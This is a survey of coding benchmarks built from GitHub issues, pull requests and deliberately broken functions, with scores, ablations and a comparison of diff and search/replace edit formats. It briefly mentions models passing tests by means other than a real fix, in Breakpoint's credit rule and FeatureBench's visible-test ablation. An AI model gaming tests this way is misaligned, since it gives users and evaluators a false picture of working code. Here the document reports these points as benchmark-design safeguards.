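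Agents improved as models did. According to the SWE-bench website, mini-SWE-agent, an agent written in about 100 lines of Python, had scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified by July 2025. Fixed pipelines also remained in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (December 2025) used a simplified version of Agentless so that training could focus on writing the patch.

A patch score therefore measures a model together with its scaffold. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, depending on the scaffold. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% on Verified with the agent tools that Brand and Denain used, while its developer reported 57.6% with Agentless. To compare models more directly, the SWE-bench team now publishes a "Bash Only" ranking, in which every model uses mini-SWE-agent.

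### Adding features instead of fixing bugs

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *FEA-Bench* from pull requests that added new functions or classes. The new code had to make up more than a quarter of the changed lines, and GPT-4o had to classify the pull request's purpose as a new feature. This produced 1,401 tasks from 83 Python repositories.

SWE-bench discards tasks like these, but FEA-Bench keeps them by giving the model the signatures of the new functions and classes. The model still has to write them and connect them to the rest of the project. The average reference solution changes about 129 lines, with 87 in the new functions and classes and about 41 elsewhere. The average for SWE-bench Verified is 14 lines.

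The best model in early 2025, DeepSeek-R1, solved about 10% of the FEA-Bench tasks with a single answer and no tools. It did about as well with retrieved files (10.5%) as with the files that the developers had edited (9.9%), whereas the gap for Claude 2 on SWE-bench was much larger. The names of the new functions probably help both the retrieval step and the model find where the code belongs. FEA-Bench therefore puts less weight on finding the right place and more on writing the code.

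The requests also differ from ordinary user requests because they include the pull request's description, which a developer usually writes after the code. The description may explain how the feature works as well as what it should do.

### Requests in users' own words

People who use coding agents often write much less than the author of a GitHub issue. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests from a public collection of sessions between developers and agents with the issue texts of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with larger projects. In 88% of the real requests, the user only stated the problem, sometimes with a minor extra such as a link. The same was true of 7% of the benchmark texts. Benchmark texts often add steps to reproduce the bug, details of the user's system or the expected behaviour.

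The researchers then rewrote existing tasks to look more like real requests. GPT-5.4 sorted the information in each issue by kind and rewrote the text in a casual style, leaving code and error messages unchanged. By removing some kinds of information, the researchers could make several versions of a task with the same hidden tests. They ended up with 381 tasks, about half of them bug fixes. RealSWE-Bench uses one version of each, in proportions that match the real requests.

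All seven models they tested did worse on the new versions, by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 42.1% to 36.7%. The average drop was about 9 points for bug fixes and under 4 for feature requests.

The casual style had little effect. For bug fixes, stating the desired behaviour in the request improved results by about 8 points. Steps to reproduce the bug and details of the user's system made no measurable difference, perhaps because an agent that can run code can often work these out. For feature requests, explaining why the user wanted the feature improved results by up to 7 points.

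Some of this drop may come from the hidden tests, which still check the behaviour in the original issue even when the shorter request no longer mentions it. If a user wrote only "fix the weird post urls", a model might replace the double hyphens with underscores and fail, though that would satisfy the request. A real user could also correct the agent in the next message, which the benchmark doesn't allow. The results do show that scores on full GitHub issues overestimate how often an agent will get a short request right the first time.

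### Building tasks automatically

SWE-bench covers only 12 projects, largely because setting up old software by hand is slow. In *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*, Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev (2025) automated this work with SetupAgent, a system in which a language model reads a project's documentation and configuration files and proposes commands to install the project and run its tests. SetupAgent tries the commands in a clean container and returns any errors to the model, which revises the commands, for up to four rounds. To recreate the original conditions, it excludes library versions released after the issue. It accepts the setup if at least 95% of the tests pass.

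For SWEE-Bench, the researchers started with the 8,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI. Of these, 2,377 had a permissive licence and at least one pull request that met the SWE-bench conditions. SetupAgent got only 514 of them working. The researchers took up to ten pull requests from each. After further setup failures and the fail-to-pass check, 885 tasks from 366 repositories remained. The selection still favours projects that are easy to install, but they are typically much less popular than those in SWE-bench. The median project has 365 GitHub stars, against about 16,000 for SWE-bench.

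| | SWE-bench | SWE-bench Verified | FEA-Bench | SWEE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,294 | 500 | 1,401 | 885 |
| Repositories | 12 | 12 | 83 | 366 |
| Average files changed | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Average lines changed | 38 | 14 | 129 | 170 |

The line counts come from different papers, which count slightly differently, but the differences between the benchmarks are much larger than that.

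Using GPT-4o and the same agent, Vergopoulos and colleagues measured success rates of 15.1% on SWEE-Bench and 16.6% on SWE-bench. The small gap is surprising because fixes in SWEE-Bench are about four times as long, and longer fixes were associated with lower success on both benchmarks. The gap may be small because SWEE-Bench's projects average 77 files, against nearly 1,500 in SWE-bench, which makes the code that needs changing easier to find. The same agent solved only 10.2% of SWA-Bench, a companion set of 535 tasks from 44 applications. SWE-bench contains only libraries, which other programmers build on, so its scores may not predict performance on applications well.

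SetupAgent still has to recreate an old environment for each task. *Change2Task* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by putting the old bug back into a recent version of the project. The simplest way is to apply the developers' fix in reverse, but this often fails because the code has changed since. For example, if the blog's developers later moved `slugify` to another file and made it strip accents as well, the reversed fix would no longer match the code.

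Change2Task then looks for the corresponding code in the new version and restores the old lines there. If that fails too, an agent gets up to four attempts to rewrite the current code so that the bug returns. The relevant tests must pass on the working code, fail once the bug is back, and pass again after a repair, while other tests must pass throughout.

The researchers tried three methods on the same 100 bug fixes. Reversing the fix directly gave 13 usable tasks. PR Mirror, an earlier method in which a model undoes the change, gave 62. Change2Task gave 81, but needed 215 model calls, compared with 100 for PR Mirror. The proportions were similar in a larger comparison on 621 bug fixes, where direct reversal gave 81 usable tasks, PR Mirror 387 and Change2Task 500. These bug fixes came from existing benchmarks, so they already had working tests, and the success rate would probably be lower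 on a project's unfiltered history.

A restored bug could be easier or harder to fix than the original. To check, Qi and colleagues ran four agents on the old and new versions of 900 tasks. The agents solved 41.1% of each set, and individual results matched 89.7% of the time. Some of the mismatches are probably chance, since an agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Because several tasks could share one up-to-date environment, setup took 58% less time. The total cost fell by only 11%, partly because the agent that restores the bugs also costs money.

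The team also made 1,000 tasks from 11 private company repositories, where GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 11% per attempt. Models can't have seen this code on GitHub, which may explain part of the low score. For 727 of the tasks, they also had far less information than a GitHub issue would give them, because the description is just a tidied-up pull request title.

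## Controlled tasks made by removing or breaking functions

The replace and patch versions of the `slugify` task differ in several ways, including the description the model gets and whether it has to find the function itself. If a model passes one version and fails the other, the result doesn't show which difference mattered.

Researchers have therefore built tasks by damaging code themselves. They usually take a repository whose tests pass, remove or break functions of their choice, and ask a model to restore the lost behaviour. The original code is the reference solution. Because the researchers know what is missing, they can vary one difficulty at a time, such as whether the model is told where the damage is. In several of these benchmarks, the damage is a set of missing function bodies, as in a replace task, but the model may edit any code outside the tests, as in a patch task.

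### Hiding the location of the damage

In *Breakpoint*, Hariharan, Girit and colleagues (2025) made 930 tasks by damaging functions in 30 Python repositories, each with at least 1,000 GitHub stars and a test suite that passed in full within a minute. They kept a task only if the damage made at least five tests fail.

Breakpoint has two modes. Remove mode is close to a replace task, because the model is told which function has lost its body and may change only that one. Unlike the models in most replace benchmarks, it works as an agent that can search and read the repository, submit an attempt, see the test errors and try again. The usual limit is 16 tool calls and four submissions.

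In discovery mode, the function keeps its body but contains a bug. OpenAI's o4-mini writes the bugs, with instructions to make them hard to find and fix, and it can run the tests to check that they cause failures. In `slugify`, it might change `split()` to `split(" ")`. The model under test is given the failing tests and told that there is one bug, but it has to find the bug itself.

The model can rewrite any function, but it gets credit only if it changes the damaged one. Hariharan and colleagues added this rule to stop models from passing by making the tests succeed some other way. The rule also excludes some reasonable repairs, such as tidying up post titles before they reach `slugify`, even if every test passes.

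When a model identified the damaged function, it solved the task in 59% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. Overall success rates were much lower, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the bug. Error messages from a failed attempt also helped less in discovery mode, where even a second submission barely improved results. Every model did noticeably better on its second submission in remove mode, though it gained little after that. The difference is probably because it is easier to tell from an error message what is wrong with a new function body than which of hundreds of functions contains a bug.

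Comparing the two modes does not isolate the effect of hiding the location, because the modes also differ in the kind of damage. In discovery mode, most of the correct code is still there. The researchers who built the benchmark tried four tasks from each mode and solved all eight, in 4 to 30 minutes each. They generally found the discovery tasks easier. This is weak evidence, because they tried few tasks and already knew the benchmark, but rewriting a missing body can clearly be more work than fixing a hidden bug. A better comparison would test the same bug with and without its location revealed.

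### Long functions and central functions

Hariharan and colleagues also wanted to know what makes a function hard to restore. They distinguished local complexity, the difficulty of the function itself, from system-level complexity, the difficulty of understanding how it fits into the program.

Their measure of local complexity is the number of lines of code. For system-level complexity, they used the call graph, a map of which functions call which others, and calculated each function's harmonic centrality:

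*H*(*f*) = Σ 1 / *d*(*g*, *f*)

The sum covers every other function *g* in the project, and *d*(*g*, *f*) is the number of calls on the shortest route from *g* to *f*. Functions with no route to *f* add nothing. Suppose `page_url` calls `slugify`, and two other functions call `page_url`. Then `page_url` adds 1 to the centrality of `slugify` and the other two add ½ each, for a total of 2.

In remove mode, success fell as function length or centrality rose. An increase of one standard deviation in length cut the odds of success by about 55%, and the same increase in centrality cut them by about 20%. These increases would lower a 50% chance of success to about 31% for length and 44% for centrality. When the researchers selected functions in roughly the top tenth on both kinds of measure, each model's performance fell by nearly 40%.

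The evidence for centrality is weaker than the evidence for length. Long functions also tend to be central, and adding centrality to a statistical model that already included length barely improved its fit. The paper also defines centrality inconsistently. In the main text, it is the number of functions that lead to *f*, as above, but in the appendix it is the number of functions that *f* can reach. A small helper used everywhere and a large function that coordinates many others could be difficult for different reasons, so it's hard to know what the 20% figure means. In discovery mode, neither length nor centrality clearly explained which tasks were hard.

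The two measures did help describe how models improve. The reasoning model o4-mini solved longer functions than GPT-4o did, but not more central ones. When given four times as many tool calls and submissions, o4-mini solved tasks that were somewhat longer and considerably more central. This makes sense if better reasoning mainly helps a model write a complicated function, while extra tool calls let it read more of the surrounding project.

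### Writing and fixing the same code

If some models are better at finding faults and others at editing code, their ranking will depend on the benchmark's format. *A Real-World Benchmark for Evaluating Fine-Grained Issue Solving Capabilities* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gave an early sign of this with FAUN-Eval, which uses GitHub issues with known fixes and splits the work into separate tasks. In one, the model receives the issue and a list of the project's folders and must name the file that needs changing. In another, it receives the file and must write the change.

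Hu and colleagues tested ten models and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o stood out at locating faults, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 at editing. The editing result is weak evidence because they scored the edits by their similarity to the developers' code and did not run tests.

*CoreCodeBench* (Fu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger comparison because it uses tests. It contains 1,524 tasks made from 12 Python repositories. The researchers recorded which functions ran during each test, and a language model then picked out the block of code that held each function's main logic. They used a block only if removing it made tests fail.

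They could turn the same block into three tasks:

- **Writing from a description** (511 tasks). The block is missing, and GPT-4o has written an account of what it should do.
- **Writing from tests** (278 tasks). The block is missing, and the model sees the unit tests instead of a description.
- **Fixing a bug** (315 tasks). The code is present but faulty. The model sees the tests and the error messages, and markers show where the faulty section begins and ends.

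To create the bugs, a strong model designed a mistake and a smaller model wrote the faulty code. When GPT-4o did both jobs, it tended to produce trivial errors, such as replacing `min` with `max`. The two-stage method produced messier bugs, including wrong argument names and variables that overwrite each other.

Three more task types combine several functions that call one another, and another 91 difficult tasks combine even more functions. In every type, the model gives a single answer containing only the missing or corrected code. It can't explore the repository or run anything, and it never has to find the fault. CoreCodeBench therefore compares writing code with repairing it, but doesn't test the searching that makes up much of a patch task.

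The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each model's answer passed all the tests. It leaves out the tasks with several bugs, of which there are only ten.

| Model | Write from description | Write from tests | Fix a bug | Write several functions from descriptions | Write several functions, some from tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.2 | 73.4 | 62.8 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.3 | 61.2 | 51.7 | 16.1 | 17.8 |
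| GPT-5.2 | 57.7 | 67.4 | 53.6 | 3.8 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.1 | 57.6 | 41.0 | 15.4 | 10.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 52.6 | 65.2 | 42.5 | 6.8 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 57.4 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 12.8 | 8.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 59.0 | 51.0 | 29.6 | 8.8 | 5.6 |
| Seed-1.6 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 41.6 | 0.3 | 7.6 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 23.1 | 33.2 | 18.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

The ranking changes with the task. Kimi K2 is fourth of nine at writing from a description but eighth at fixing bugs, while Seed-1.6 is eighth at writing from a description and fifth at fixing bugs. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the top two, are practically tied at writing from a description, but Gemini leads by 11 points at fixing bugs and 12 at writing from tests. The margins of error are about 5 points for writing from a description and 6 to 8 for the other single-function tasks, so many of the smaller differences could be chance. The reversal between Kimi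 K2 and Seed-1.6 is probably too large to be chance. An earlier version of the benchmark, which Fu, Guan and colleagues (2025) also called *CoreCodeBench*, had a different leader for each of the three tasks as well: Claude 3.7 Sonnet for writing from a description, o4-mini for writing from tests and GPT-4.1 for fixing bugs.

Models were also inconsistent across versions of the same function. Among functions where they solved at least one version, even Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro solved both less than 70% of the time. Claude's figure would have been somewhat under half if its successes on the different versions had been independent.

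Eight of the nine models scored lower at fixing bugs than at writing code from a description, and Fu and colleagues conclude that diagnosing faulty logic is harder for models than writing code. But the reference answers are also longer for bug fixes, averaging 38 lines compared with 17 for writing from a description, because the marked section in a bug-fixing task can cover the whole function. Scores on all three tasks fell as the code got longer, so length may explain part of the gap.

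The descriptions may also give away too much. One published example describes the missing block almost line by line, including which counter to increase and which flags to set. Turning that into Python is much easier than writing a function from a typical docstring. The builders discarded most descriptions that failed to improve the scores of a group of test models. Even so, when engineers inspected 360 of the remaining tasks, they judged about a fifth inadequate.

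The tasks with several functions, about four on average, were much harder. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 67.2% to 18.4% when it had to write them from descriptions. Most of that drop is expected, because a model that gets each function right 67% of the time would get four right about 20% of the time if its mistakes were independent. GPT-5.2 is the clearest exception. The same calculation gives about 11%, but it scored only 3.8%, so writing several related functions in one answer seems to have caused it extra trouble. Fu and colleagues noticed that models wrote the functions in the order of the prompt and didn't start with the helpers that the others depended on.

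Across 12 models, the rank correlations between SWE-bench and the six CoreCodeBench task types lay between −0.31 and 0.24, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With only 12 models, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero, so they are not evidence that a model's score for single answers about marked code predicts its rank on SWE-bench, where models usually work as agents and have to find the code first.

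### Removing a whole feature

A feature such as a blog's news feed may depend on dozens of functions that developers wrote in several pull requests over months or years. A benchmark based on single pull requests can include only part of that work. Three benchmarks instead create tasks by running a feature's tests, recording which functions the tests execute and removing the bodies of those functions. The model must then rebuild the feature.

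To build *SWE-Dev*, Du, Cai and colleagues (2025) started with 8,000 popular Python packages and found 1,072 whose tests ran and passed. They traced which functions each test file ran, arranged them in a tree showing which called which, and removed those that implemented the core of the feature. GPT-4o wrote a requirements document from the tests and improved the original docstrings. The dataset has 14,000 tasks for training models and 500 for testing them. The researchers could make tasks harder by removing more layers of the tree. Easy tasks have one or two layers, and hard tasks have three or more, usually with at least five functions that depend on one another.

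Removing every function that the news feed's tests use would also break ordinary pages, because they too need `slugify`, which the feed uses to make its links. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by also tracing five other test files. It starts from the functions that the feature's tests target and follows their calls to find code to remove, but keeps any function that the other tests use. In the blog, it would remove `build_feed` but keep `slugify`. The researchers then checked that the feature's tests failed, that the other tests still passed, and that putting the code back fixed the failures.

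In *SWE-Nexus*, Yu, Miao and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to six programming languages and to combinations of features. They removed the function bodies recorded for a single test file and checked that at least one of its tests failed. They then merged up to nine such sets from the same repository and checked again that every test file was affected. Unlike FeatureBench, SWE-Nexus doesn't protect shared code, so removing `slugify` could break the pages as well as the feed.

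| | SWE-Dev | FeatureBench | SWE-Nexus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | 500 | 200 | 600 |
| Repositories | 39 | 24 | 105 |
| Languages | Python | Python | Python, Go, Java, JavaScript, Kotlin, TypeScript |
| Lines in the reference solution | 190 (average) | 790 (average when the repository is available) | 433 (median, counting added and deleted lines) |
| Best score | 56.4% on hard tasks (Claude Opus 4.1) | 12.5% (GPT-5.1-Codex) | 37.8% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

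The scores come from different models on tasks of very different sizes, so they don't show which kind of description or which method of removal is harder. Comparisons within each benchmark are more useful.

Du and colleagues first tested models on SWE-Dev by giving them only the relevant code and asking for a single answer. The best models solved about half of the easy tasks and about a fifth of the hard ones. Agents solved more than half of the hard tasks, but they used newer models, which may explain some of the improvement. In a fairer comparison using the same model, GPT-4o-mini solved 11.1% of the hard tasks with a single answer and 20.0% when it criticised and revised its own work.

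FeatureBench gives the clearest evidence about what a task description needs to contain. Its descriptions are long, averaging about 4,800 words for tasks in an existing repository, and include the names, inputs and locations of the functions that the tests will call. On a random sample of 30 tasks, Zhou and colleagues changed one part of this information at a time:

| Information given | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1-Codex |
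|---|---|---|
| Standard description | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Without function signatures and import paths | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| With the hidden tests visible | 60.0% | 63.3% |

Without the signatures, Gemini solved two fewer tasks and GPT-5.1-Codex one fewer, differences too small to conclude much from. Showing the agents the tests greatly increased the number of tasks they solved. The tests settle details that even a long description leaves open, and an agent can keep running them until they pass. Some of the extra passes may come from code that handles the tested cases and little else. But the result suggests that many failures on this benchmark happen because the agent doesn't know exactly what the tests require or can't check its work, rather than because it can't write the code.

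Models also had to build some features from scratch, without any of the original repository. GPT-5.1-Codex solved 13.9% of the tasks in an existing repository and 5.9% of the from-scratch tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 solved 11.4% and 8.8%. The percentages imply there were only 34 from-scratch tasks, so 5.9% is two tasks. The surrounding code probably helps, but these figures can't show how much.

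When Claude Opus 4.5 failed on FeatureBench, its code most often crashed because it used a name that wasn't defined where it was used. Zhou and colleagues also saw the model guess the inputs or attributes of code in other files instead of opening those files to check. Although Claude could explore the whole repository, it made much the same mistakes as GPT-4 did on replace tasks in R2E-Eval1.

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of SWE-bench Verified but only 5.2% of the FeatureBench tasks from repositories that also appear in SWE-bench. Because the repositories overlap, unfamiliar projects can't be the main explanation for the gap. The comparison still doesn't isolate the difference between fixing bugs and adding features, because the feature tasks need many times more code, and that code has to pass more tests.

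SWE-Nexus shows more directly how scores fall as tasks grow. Its difficulty levels depend on the number of test files and the size of the reference solution. Using Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, 12 models solved an average of 55.2% of easy tasks, 20.4% of medium tasks and 7.4% of hard tasks. Allowing four attempts per task raised the average on hard tasks only to 10.2%, so bad luck on a single attempt doesn't explain most failures.

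Which model led also depended on the agent scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with Claude Code and OpenCode, at 37.8% and 29.7% respectively, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 tied for first with Cline at 31.2%. On partly completed tasks, GPT-5.5 recovered more of the missing behaviour than Claude Opus 4.8 did with Claude Code.

These tasks combine replacing and patching, since the agent rewrites missing function bodies but has to discover how many repairs the project needs. In one successful run, the agent worked on cloud-init, a tool for setting up cloud servers, with 22 function bodies missing. It found and rewrote the functions for reading two kinds of network configuration file, and its first checks passed. When it ran more of the project's tests, it got 14 failures and 12 errors. It traced these to another missing function, a helper in a different file that removes duplicates, and wrote that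 too.

### Several bugs at once

In Breakpoint's discovery mode, Hariharan and colleagues also increased the number of bugs, planting them in functions no more than four steps apart on the call graph. They allowed o4-mini 32 tool calls and eight test runs, twice the usual limit. Its success rate fell sharply as the number of bugs rose, and it solved none of the tasks with four bugs.

CoreCodeBench has ten tasks with two bugs each, and none of the nine models solved any of them, even though all the faulty sections were marked. Fu and colleagues saw cases where a model could fix each bug separately but not both together. Ten tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, and o1-mini scored 20% on this type of task in an earlier version of the benchmark.

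Both benchmarks use bugs written by language models. In *CODEWALK*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) instead combined bugs that developers had made and fixed. They linked two bugs if the developers' fixes changed the same file, and built tasks from groups of two or three linked bugs. To get all the bugs into one version of the project, they went back to the starting commit of the bug that was fixed first, then added the tests for every bug. They kept a group only if each bug's tests failed before the developers' fixes were applied and all the tests passed afterward.

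One task comes from tabulate, a Python library that prints tables, and has two bugs in the same function. One shifts the column headings when the user hides the row labels, and the other creates headings for an empty table. The developers' two fixes are short. The agent gets the failing tests, which it can run as often as its budget allows, but it gets no bug reports and isn't told how many bugs there are.

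The last column of the table shows what the three-bug score would be if a model's chance of fixing each bug stayed the same and its failures were independent.

| Model | One bug | Two bugs | Three bugs | Three bugs, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 86.5% | 78.6% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 82.0% | 61.5% | 43.5% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5% | 17.5% | 6.5% | 8.2% |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, did about as badly as expected from its single-bug score. The two stronger models did worse than expected. Fang and colleagues call a failure an interference error if the model had fixed every bug in the group separately. These errors accounted for all of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, 39% of Kimi K3's and only 8% of Qwen3.5-9B's.

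The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is true by definition, because the model had solved every single-bug task, so any later failure had to count as interference. The drop is still informative, since a model that solves 200 out of 200 single bugs would rarely fail on three by chance. One fix may have undone another, which is plausible when both change the same function, or the agent may have run out of steps before fixing everything. The definition counts both cases as interference.

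CodeWalk also runs only the tests for the bugs in the group, so these scores are probably higher than if it also ran pass-to-pass tests. On the other hand, the agent gets no description of the problems, while a maintainer facing three bug reports would have one for each.

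## How a model's edit is written down and applied

In both kinds of task, the model answers in text that must specify the change exactly enough for a program to make it. Even a correct fix fails if it is written in a form the harness can't use, so scores depend partly on the format of the answer.

A replace task fixes where the new code goes, but a patch must specify the location of each change. SWE-bench takes a unified diff, stored as text in a field called `model_patch`. The model can write its edits in another notation if a scaffold converts them to a diff. In Agentless, for example, the model writes search/replace blocks.

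### Three ways to write one fix

Suppose `slugify` is the last function in the file `blog/text.py` and starts on line 12. The simplest notation is the whole function with the change already made:

```python
def slugify(text, sep="-"):
    """Return text in lower case with its words joined by sep."""
    return sep.join(text.lower().split())
```

A program finds the old function by name and replaces it with the model's new version. The model has to repeat every unchanged line, which is slow for a long function and gives the model many chances to accidentally change something.

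A search/replace block contains only the code that changes, first the old version and then the new one:

```
blog/text.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    return sep.join(text.lower().split(" "))
=======
    return sep.join(text.lower().split())
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

The unified diff is the format that programmers see on GitHub:

```diff
--- a/blog/text.py
+++ b/blog/text.py
@@ -12,3 +12,3 @@
 def slugify(text, sep="-"):
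     """Return text in lower case with its words joined by sep."""
-    return sep.join(text.lower().split(" "))
+    return sep.join(text.lower().split())
```

The first two lines name the file before and after the change. The line with the `@@` signs is the header of a hunk, which is one block of changes. `-12,3` means the hunk covers three lines of the old file, starting at line 12, and `+12,3` means the same for the new file. Below the header, a minus sign marks a removed line, a plus sign an added line, and a space a context line, which stays the same and helps show where the change belongs.

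The old count is the number of context and removed lines, and the new count is the number of context and added lines. Both are three here. If the fix had added two lines instead of one, the header would have to be `@@ -12,3 +12,4 @@`, and any later hunk in the file would start one line further down in the new version than in the old. Models write from beginning to end, so they have to give these counts before writing the lines.

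### How edits fail

SWE-bench's harness tries up to three commands to apply a diff. The first requires the context to match exactly. The second applies the hunks that fit and sets the others aside, and the third tolerates up to five mismatched lines of context. The harness records a failure only if all three fail.

A wrong starting line number often does no harm, because the commands also search for the context elsewhere in the file. It matters when the same lines occur in two places, since only the line number then shows which one the model meant. A wrong line count is more serious, because the commands use it to find where the hunk ends. If the header specifies four lines and only three follow, they reject the diff as malformed.

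Context lines cause trouble when the model writes them from memory. If it wrote "lowercase" instead of "lower case" in the docstring, the strict command would reject the diff, though the most lenient one might accept it. The cloud company CoreWeave tells users that a failed patch probably is malformed, was made for the wrong commit or has incorrect whitespace.

Search/replace blocks need no line numbers or counts, but the search text has to match the file exactly and occur only once. A tab in place of the four spaces would make the block above fail. A second function in the file that ended with the same `return` line might also make it fail, because the search text would match in two places. The model can avoid the double match by including more of the surrounding code, such as the `def slugify` line.

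An edit can also apply but still fail because the new code is wrongly indented. If the replacement line began with two spaces instead of four, Python would be unable to load the file, and every test that imports it would fail, including tests of other functions. The same mistake can break a whole function, as it probably did for some models on RealCode.

When a diff doesn't apply, the harness has no test results, as the code in SWE-bench's *Harness API* shows, and the task counts as unsolved. Running the tests anyway would give the same result, because the fail-to-pass tests would fail on the unchanged repository. A maintainer who received the `slugify` diff with a wrong count could work out the intended change and make it in seconds. Counting the task as unsolved is fair for a system that has to work without that help, but it is weak evidence of whether the model understood the bug.

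### Counting the patches that apply

Some researchers report patch well-formedness, the share of tasks for which the model's patch applies without errors. In 2024, Princeton NLP, the group behind SWE-agent, published an evaluation log that lists 36 patches by GPT-4. Of these, 34 applied and only 5 solved their task.

Current agents rarely produce patches that fail to apply. *MULTI-SWT-BENCH* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent on a related task, in which the agent writes tests that reproduce a reported bug. Between 93.8% and 100% of the patches applied, while success rates ranged from 12% to 65%.

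Small models have more trouble. In *SWE-Tester*, Soni, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained five open models on the same kind of task, using search/replace blocks. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B produced a patch that applied in only 18% of tasks, even though the scaffold could choose among 32 candidates. After training, this rose to 85%, and the success rate rose from 0.2% to 6.2%. A patch that applies can still fail the task. Even before training, Gemma-3-12B's patches applied in 86% of tasks, but it succeeded in fewer than 1%.

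### Which notation suits which model

*GPT code editing benchmarks* (2023) is an early comparison of notations from Aider, an open-source tool for editing code by chatting with a model. It uses 133 Python exercises to compare two ways of writing an edit, as the whole file or as blocks of original and updated code much like search/replace blocks. In each format, the model wrote its edits either as ordinary text or as structured data through OpenAI's function-calling feature.

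Whole files in ordinary text worked best for GPT-3.5. The June 2023 version solved 39% of the exercises on its first attempt with whole files, but only about 19% with blocks. It often filled the two halves of a block with the entire old and new files instead of only the lines to change. GPT-4 did about equally well with both formats, so Aider used blocks for it, which were faster and cheaper. Every model did worse with function calls. The more complicated formats led to worse code as well as more formatting errors, perhaps because the model had to attend to the code and the format at once.

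In Aider's exercises, the model also had to solve the problem. Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025), in *Diff-XYZ*, removed that part. They took 1,000 real commits in five programming languages, each changing one file, and treated every commit as an equation: new code − old code = diff. The model gets two of the three parts and has to produce the third, which makes three tasks:

- **Apply.** Given the old code and the diff, write the new code.
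- **Anti-apply.** Given the new code and the diff, recover the old code.
- **Generate.** Given the old and new code, write the diff.

The generation task is the closest to what a benchmark asks of a model, except that the model can already see the finished code, so it can fail only in writing the edit down. The researchers applied each generated edit to the old code and checked whether the result matched the new code, ignoring blank lines. They compared four notations: the standard unified diff, a version without numbers in the header, a version with ADD, DEL and CON (for context) in place of the one-character marks, and search/replace blocks. The table shows the percentage of exact matches.

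| Model | Unified diff | Without line numbers | With word markers | Search/replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81 | 69 | 8 | 95 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82 | 83 | 66 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 30 | 1 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23 | 17 | 1 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 6 | 5 | 0 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50 | 44 | 0 | 7 |

Search/replace blocks were clearly best for the larger models. They also helped every Qwen model except the smallest, which scored zero with all four notations. The exception to this pattern was GPT-4.1-nano, which did far better with unified diffs. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that the small open models gain little from any choice of notation, but the Qwen results suggest that search/replace helps most of them somewhat, even though their scores stay low.

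Wrong line numbers can explain few of the unified-diff failures here, although researchers often blame them for the format's weakness. Glukhov and colleagues ignored the headers that contain them unless they needed the headers to settle where a change belonged, which was the case for less than 1% of the data. Removing the numbers made GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 perform worse. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the numbers help a model keep its hunks in order, and that models have seen few diffs without them. Most failures probably came from lines that did not match the file. In a separate run, 97% of GPT-4o's unified diffs had valid syntax, but only 58% applied.

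A model's familiarity with a format also affects its results. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to write edits in its own V4A format. When the prompt didn't describe the unified diff format, the model often used V4A instead, and only 43% of its answers were valid unified diffs, compared with 99% when the prompt did describe it. A benchmark that requires one format can therefore favour models trained on it. All these models date from 2025 or earlier and answered in one pass without extended reasoning, so newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes.

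### Letting the agent edit the files

Most agents edit the files in their container instead of writing the final diff themselves. When an agent finishes, the scaffold uses Git, the program that tracks changes in a repository, to compare the edited files with the original commit. Git generates the diff, so its line numbers, counts and context are right.

The agent still needs some notation for each edit. It might run a command that replaces one string with another, or use an editing tool that takes search and replacement text. Epoch AI gives recent OpenAI models OpenAI's `apply_patch` tool when it runs SWE-bench Verified. If the search text for `slugify` doesn't match the file, the editing tool returns an error, and the agent can reread the file and retry. The agent loses one step to a mistake that would have made a single-answer model fail the whole task.

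An agent can also finish without leaving any change for Git to record. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as an agent on SWE-bench Lite, and 42% of its submissions were empty.

### Training on search/replace blocks

Zhu, Chen and colleagues developed the Clean-PR training method partly to reduce such failures. They started with 16.4 million GitHub pull requests and removed those that developers had not merged, that bots had written or that changed no real code. Next, they converted the developers' diffs into search/replace blocks, each with just enough code to identify one place in the file. They then applied the blocks to the old code and discarded any pull request whose blocks did not reproduce the new code exactly. About two million pull requests went into the training set, none from repositories in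 SWE-bench.

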